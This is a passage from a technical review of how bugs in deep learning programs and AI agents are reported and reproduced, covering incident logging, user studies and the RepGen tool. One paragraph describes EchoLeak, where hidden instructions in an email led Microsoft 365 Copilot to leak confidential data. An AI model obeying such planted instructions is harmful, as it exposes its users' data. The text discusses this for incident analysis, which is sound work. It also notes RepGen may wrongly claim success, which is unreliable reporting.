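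The study also gives some idea of how hard it can be to tell whether the harness or the model is at fault. Users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it in 168 of the 255 cases. Across all 255, developers accepted a change to the harness in 62, attributed the problem to the model in 39, responded without settling where the repair belonged in 116, and did not respond in 38. Better records would not resolve all of these disputes, because some are about what a harness should guard against, but it is hard to start resolving them without a record of the model's response.

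### What investigators need

A user who reports a failed agent often can't see its system prompt, its intermediate reasoning or the exact model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) therefore separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, records of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. In serious cases, investigators might also get secure access to the model.

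Most of this has a counterpart in the five kinds of component information. Prompts and retrieved documents correspond to data, temperature corresponds to a hyperparameter, and the activity log extends the error trace. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's autonomy, which a deep learning bug report doesn't need to cover. Investigators need to know how much the agent was designed to do without human approval, and how much it could actually do during the incident.

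Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but omit details that would explain why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the detailed logs, the model's reasoning traces and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's patch to find the cause and judge the patch.

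European law will require some of these records. Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the requirement that providers keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on personal data, provide otherwise. An annotated copy of *Article 12* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

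These logs are meant for traceability, which requires less information than reproduction. A log can show that a system rejected an application at 10:42 without preserving the model version, settings and inputs needed to reproduce the rejection. The rules also cover only high-risk systems, so they may not apply to many of the coding agents and chatbots in bug studies.

### When the records are private

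Privacy limits hindered Anthropic's 2025 investigation of its Claude models. Users had complained that answers became worse between early August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate faults: the company's system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in certain outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often.

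Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls kept engineers from "examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The restriction applied particularly to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and it hindered the work. Even so, Anthropic announced on 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations.

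Anthropic had good reason not to let its engineers read everything, because conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets or information about people who never agreed to use the service. Ezell and colleagues note that some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores no data by default, and they accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has pseudonymised or aggregated, so removing names does not fully protect that information.

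One compromise is to ask users for consent to share their conversation when they report a problem. Engineers then get the evidence for that failure without getting access to everyone else's conversations. This works less well for silent errors, because users are less likely to notice and report them.

If the training data is private, the reporter can often share a description of it instead: the shape of the arrays, the type and range of each variable, the number of missing values and the proportion of each class. The description also needs some care, because the highest salary in a small company may identify one person. The reporter can use the description to generate artificial data and run the faulty program on it. If the bug still appears, they can share the artificial data with the report. If it disappears, they should say so, because that suggests the cause lies in a property of the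 real data that the description omits. Only someone with access to the original data can make this comparison.

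## Whether hints and automated tools help developers

Shah and colleagues based their advice about edits and information on their own attempts to reproduce bugs. To test whether it helps others, they asked 22 developers, 12 from industry and 10 from academia, to reproduce two bugs each. They gave hints to half of the developers.

### How the user study worked

The team chose eight bugs, two each of the training, model, tensor and API types, and left out GPU bugs. One bug of each type needed a single edit and the other needed several. The team randomly divided the bugs into four sets, each with one easy and one hard bug. They also randomly assigned the developers to the two groups, while keeping the mix of experience similar.

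Every participant received a description of the bug, a link to the original Stack Overflow question, a notebook with the posted code, and sample code for the edits. They had no time limit, but the team told them to expect about an hour.

Shah's doctoral report includes the forms for one of the four sets. Both versions begin by describing all ten edits and all five kinds of information, so the control group had already read the study's general findings. The study therefore measures how much it helps to narrow that list down for a particular bug. A comparison with developers who hadn't seen the findings might have shown a larger effect. Both groups could also follow the link to the question and read any answers, which someone working on a new bug report can't do.

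### What a hint contained

Each hint listed three kinds of useful information and five useful edits for that type of bug, followed by one sentence from the report. To choose the sentence, the researchers took key phrases for the top kind of information and used a small language model to find the sentence closest to them in meaning. These are the two hints that Shah prints:

| | Training bug (post 59278771) | Model bug (post 39525358) |
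|---|---|---|
| Symptom | About 34% accuracy, where a tutorial promised 95% | 50% accuracy in training and 14% in validation |
| Information | Code, logs, data | Logs, model, code |
| Edits | Input data generation, import addition, version migration, hyperparameter initialization, compiler error resolution | Network construction, import addition, hyperparameter initialization, logging, dataset procurement |
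| Sentence | The user had followed a tutorial and gave the code below | The loss and accuracy after 150 epochs |

The sentence for the training bug adds very little. The one for the model bug is more useful because it gives the numbers a developer has to match. The reported loss of 0.6932 shows that the network had learned nothing, since it is almost exactly the natural logarithm of 2, the loss a network gets if it always gives two classes equal odds.

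The developers tested a slightly older version of the advice than the one in the final article. Both hints match the tables in the preprint, and the forms mention 85 reproduced bugs. The final article's tables change one of the five edits in each list, replacing version migration with dataset procurement for training bugs and logging with compiler error resolution for model bugs.

The preprint also seems to have swapped the edits for API and tensor bugs. For example, it gives input data generation a confidence of 0.5714 for API bugs, which is 12 out of 21, but the team had reproduced 21 tensor bugs and only 11 API bugs at that point. The figures in the tensor column fit a group of 11. If the hints came from this table, developers with an API bug received the edits for tensor bugs and vice versa. This would have made little difference, since the two lists share four of their five edits. The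 forms that Shah prints don't include a tensor or API bug, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Results

The group with hints did better in all four sets.

| Set | Reproduced without hints | Reproduced with hints | Minutes without hints | Minutes with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.00% | 100.00% | 24.0 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 66.66% | 83.33% | 30.1 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 83.33% | 100.00% | 42.5 | 29.9 |
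| 4 | 66.66% | 100.00% | 36.1 | 25.2 |

The average success rate across the sets was 72.91% without hints and 95.83% with them, and the group with hints took 24.35% less time. Shah and colleagues write that hints helped developers reproduce "22.92% more bugs", but this is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 31%.

The percentages imply that the control group reproduced 16 bugs in 22 attempts and the group given hints reproduced 21 in 22. If hints made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.09), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

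The final article adds a regression with a much more impressive result. After adjusting for each developer's experience and profession, it gives a p-value of 0.002 for hints and an odds ratio of 21.97, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The standard error in the article implies a 95% interval from about 3 to 153, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 7.9, since the odds were 21 to 1 with hints and 16 to 6 without.

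The regression probably exaggerates the effect. It estimates six effects from data with only seven failures, and logistic regressions tend to overstate effects when there are so few. It also includes a constant and a separate term for each of three levels of experience, which is one more term than the data can determine. This doesn't change the estimate for hints, but the estimates for experience mean little on their own.

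The attempts also weren't independent, because each person made two. Someone who struggles with one bug is more likely to struggle with the next, so 44 attempts give less evidence than 44 separate people would. Shah and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this. The control group's six failures must have come from between four and six people, compared with one person in the group with hints. If we count people instead of attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.31, depending on how the failures were distributed.

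The hints may well have helped, especially since the group that received them was also faster in every set. But the team reports no significance test for the times, and five extra bugs are too few to tell a small benefit from a large one.

### What counted as a success

In the forms they print, Shah and colleagues asked developers which edits and information could help, and why, but not whether they had reproduced the bug. The researchers judged whether a developer had succeeded by comparing these explanations with their own record of how to reproduce the bug.

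This measure may have favoured the group with hints, who had just read a list of suggested edits and information. A developer could tick the suggested boxes and write a sensible explanation without triggering the bug. For the model bug, the form with hints leaves out the question about why the edits would help and asks about the information twice. Shah, Rahman and Khomh argue that checking developers' explanations made the measure more accurate, but the output of each developer's program would have been better evidence.

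The sentence quoted from the report may also have helped the developers. Shah, Rahman and Khomh consider this threat to their findings negligible because they say participants mostly mentioned the general advice. But three of the seven comments they print mention more specific details. One developer wrote that the hint named the Iris dataset, a well-known collection of flower measurements, and two wrote about specifying particular columns. The general lists contain neither detail, so these developers probably got them from the quoted sentence or from elsewhere in the report. A third group that received only the lists would have helped separate the effect of the lists from that of the sentence.

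The figures on people's opinions of the advice are also hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues report that 40.91% of developers found the suggested edits helpful. This matches 9 people out of 22 but no whole number out of 11, so it must include people who received no hints. Perhaps they meant the general list of edits at the start of the form. Another 54.55% said that hints about information helped them decide where to look in the code, which could be 6 out of 11 or 12 out of 22. If it is 12, at least one of them had received no hint.

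### An early recommender

About a third of the developers named the lack of standard debugging tools when asked about everyday difficulties. In response, the preprint introduces a small tool called dlRepro. A user enters a Stack Overflow question number, or a description with code and tags. The tool identifies the type of bug from the tags and looks up the three kinds of information and five edits for that type. It doesn't write or run any code, so the developer still has to reproduce the bug.

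Shah and colleagues tried the tool on one question about scikit-learn (post 54028667), which it classed as an API bug. Following its advice, they reproduced the bug in 23 minutes. They also gave the report to ChatGPT and asked for help reproducing the bug, but it suggested a fix instead. This comparison is weak evidence about either tool because it covers one bug and one answer, and the researchers did most of the reproduction themselves when following the first tool's advice.

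Shah, Rahman and Khomh drop dlRepro from the final article. They announce a demonstration with the language model Llama 3 instead, but the section they refer to compares Stack Overflow with GitHub.

### How RepGen works

RepGen goes further and writes the script that reproduces the bug. Shah and colleagues presented it at a software engineering conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. It takes a bug report and the project's repository and works through these steps:

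1. Restructure the report. A language model sorts the report into observed behaviour, expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the bug. If the steps are missing, it suggests some.
2. Search the repository. RepGen splits the code into pieces, such as functions and classes, and ranks them by how well they match the report. It then adds the most relevant training loop and any other code these pieces depend on.
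3. Plan. The language model writes a plan for reproducing the bug.
4. Generate. It writes a script from the report, the code and the plan.
5. Check. RepGen checks the script's syntax and looks for mistakes such as undefined names. The language model then judges whether the script is relevant and predicts what would happen if it ran. If the prediction doesn't match the report, RepGen revises the script.
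6. Run and compare. RepGen installs the libraries, runs the script and asks a language model whether the output matches the reported failure.

The search in step 2 combines two scores, because a report may describe the faulty code without using the same words:

score = 0.45 × match in words + 0.55 × similarity in meaning

Another model then reads each of the top 20 pieces together with the report and reorders them. RepGen prepares up to five collections of code, each from a different part of the project and with its own plan. If five attempts with one collection fail, RepGen moves on to the next.

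Shah and colleagues give an example from x-transformers, a library for building transformer networks. The program failed with an error when it used two particular settings together. RepGen's first script lacked some imports, which the check for coding mistakes caught. The next script did not combine the two settings, and the language model detected that the reported symptom was missing. The revised script reproduced the bug, and the process took about five minutes.

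The team added step 6 later. In the version they evaluated, RepGen only predicted what a script would do, and the researchers ran the scripts and applied the tests described earlier. The published success rate therefore measures the scripts, not RepGen's predictions. The newer version, which Shah and colleagues describe in a separate paper, also searches the repository differently, using an agent that explores the code step by step. They haven't published a success rate for it.

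### Results on 106 bugs

RepGen reproduced 85 of 106 bugs (80.19%) from 16 GitHub projects. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 90% that the researchers achieved by hand in their first study, because the new benchmark includes only bugs that they had already reproduced themselves within an hour.

Shah and colleagues compared RepGen with 24 baselines, combining eight language models with three styles of prompt. The table shows the best result for three of these models, and two further experiments in which the strongest one received material from RepGen.

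| Set-up | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.02% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-685B | 60.38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-685B with RepGen's code and plan | 71.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-685B with the code, plan, restructured report and simple checks | 72.64% |
| RepGen | 80.19% |

RepGen writes code with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The model reproduced 33% of the bugs on its own and 80% within RepGen, which is an impressive improvement. But the baselines did not have the project's code and could not revise a script after feedback. When DeepSeek, a larger model, was given RepGen's code and plan, it trailed RepGen by nine bugs instead of 21. Much of RepGen's advantage over DeepSeek therefore seems to come from finding the right code.

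RepGen reproduced 35 bugs that DeepSeek missed with its best prompt, while DeepSeek reproduced 14 that RepGen missed. Together they reproduced 99 of the 106 bugs, so a developer might benefit from trying both.

The team also removed parts of RepGen one at a time to see which mattered. The success rate fell to 17.92% without the relevance check, 21.70% without planning, 22.64% without restructuring the report, and 46.23% without the prediction of what the script would do. Removing any one of seven parts of the search lowered it to between 21% and 35%.

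These drops are surprisingly large. Without the relevance check, RepGen did worse than its code-writing model with a plain prompt and no repository (25.47%). Perhaps the parts depend on each other so much that removing one breaks the rest. In that case, the experiment doesn't show how much each part would add to a different system. Restructuring the report, for example, seems essential to RepGen, but DeepSeek's success rate fell from 71.70% to about 65% when the researchers added the restructured report to the code and plan.

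### Whether the scripts help people

Shah and colleagues then ran a second user study, in which 27 developers worked on two bugs each. The control group of 13 received only the bug report, and the other 14 also received a script from RepGen. The success rate was 73.07% without the script and 96.42% with it. The average time fell 56.8%, from 25.7 minutes to 11.1. People with the script also reported less frustration and mental effort.

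The 23.35% improvement is again in percentage points. The rates imply 19 successes in 26 attempts against 27 in 28, and these counts reproduce the reported p-value of 0.042. The evidence is somewhat stronger than in the first study, though each person again made two attempts. This time the team asked participants whether they had reproduced the bug and looked at any logs they provided.

The task was also much easier for the group with the script. One participant described running the code, confirming the TensorFlow version and seeing the expected error. This shows that a working script saves time, which is useful but not very surprising. It doesn't show what happens when RepGen produces a wrong script, as it did for about a fifth of the benchmark. A developer might waste time on such a script, or believe that it reproduces the bug when it doesn't. The 11 minutes also exclude the four or five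 that RepGen usually takes to write the script, although the developer can do something else while it runs.

### Where RepGen fails

Of the 21 bugs that RepGen could not reproduce, ten involved incompatible or changed libraries, six depended on particular data or files, and five needed a particular environment, such as several graphics cards. When the team replaced the small model with GPT-4.1, RepGen reproduced five of the library bugs, two of the environment bugs and one of the data bugs. A stronger model may contain more information about recent library versions, but it can't supply a missing image file or a second machine.

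Shah and colleagues acknowledge that RepGen can't reconstruct private datasets, outside services or specialised hardware, and that it works only with Python projects. They warn that it may report that it has reproduced a bug when it hasn't, particularly a silent bug, because the language model can misread the output. RepGen saves the script and logs so that a developer can check them.

Shah and colleagues left most other tools for reproducing bugs automatically out of their evaluation. Many of these tools replay taps and clicks in phone apps, which doesn't help with deep learning training programs. They found that LIBRO, which uses a language model to write tests from bug reports, reproduced none of the deep learning bugs. They left out two newer systems, AEGIS and Otter++, because the systems' developers had not released the materials needed to run them.

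All eight language models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also did not test a general coding agent that could search the repository and run its own code. Such an agent could do much of what RepGen does without a specialised workflow, so it would be a stronger and more useful baseline than a single prompt.
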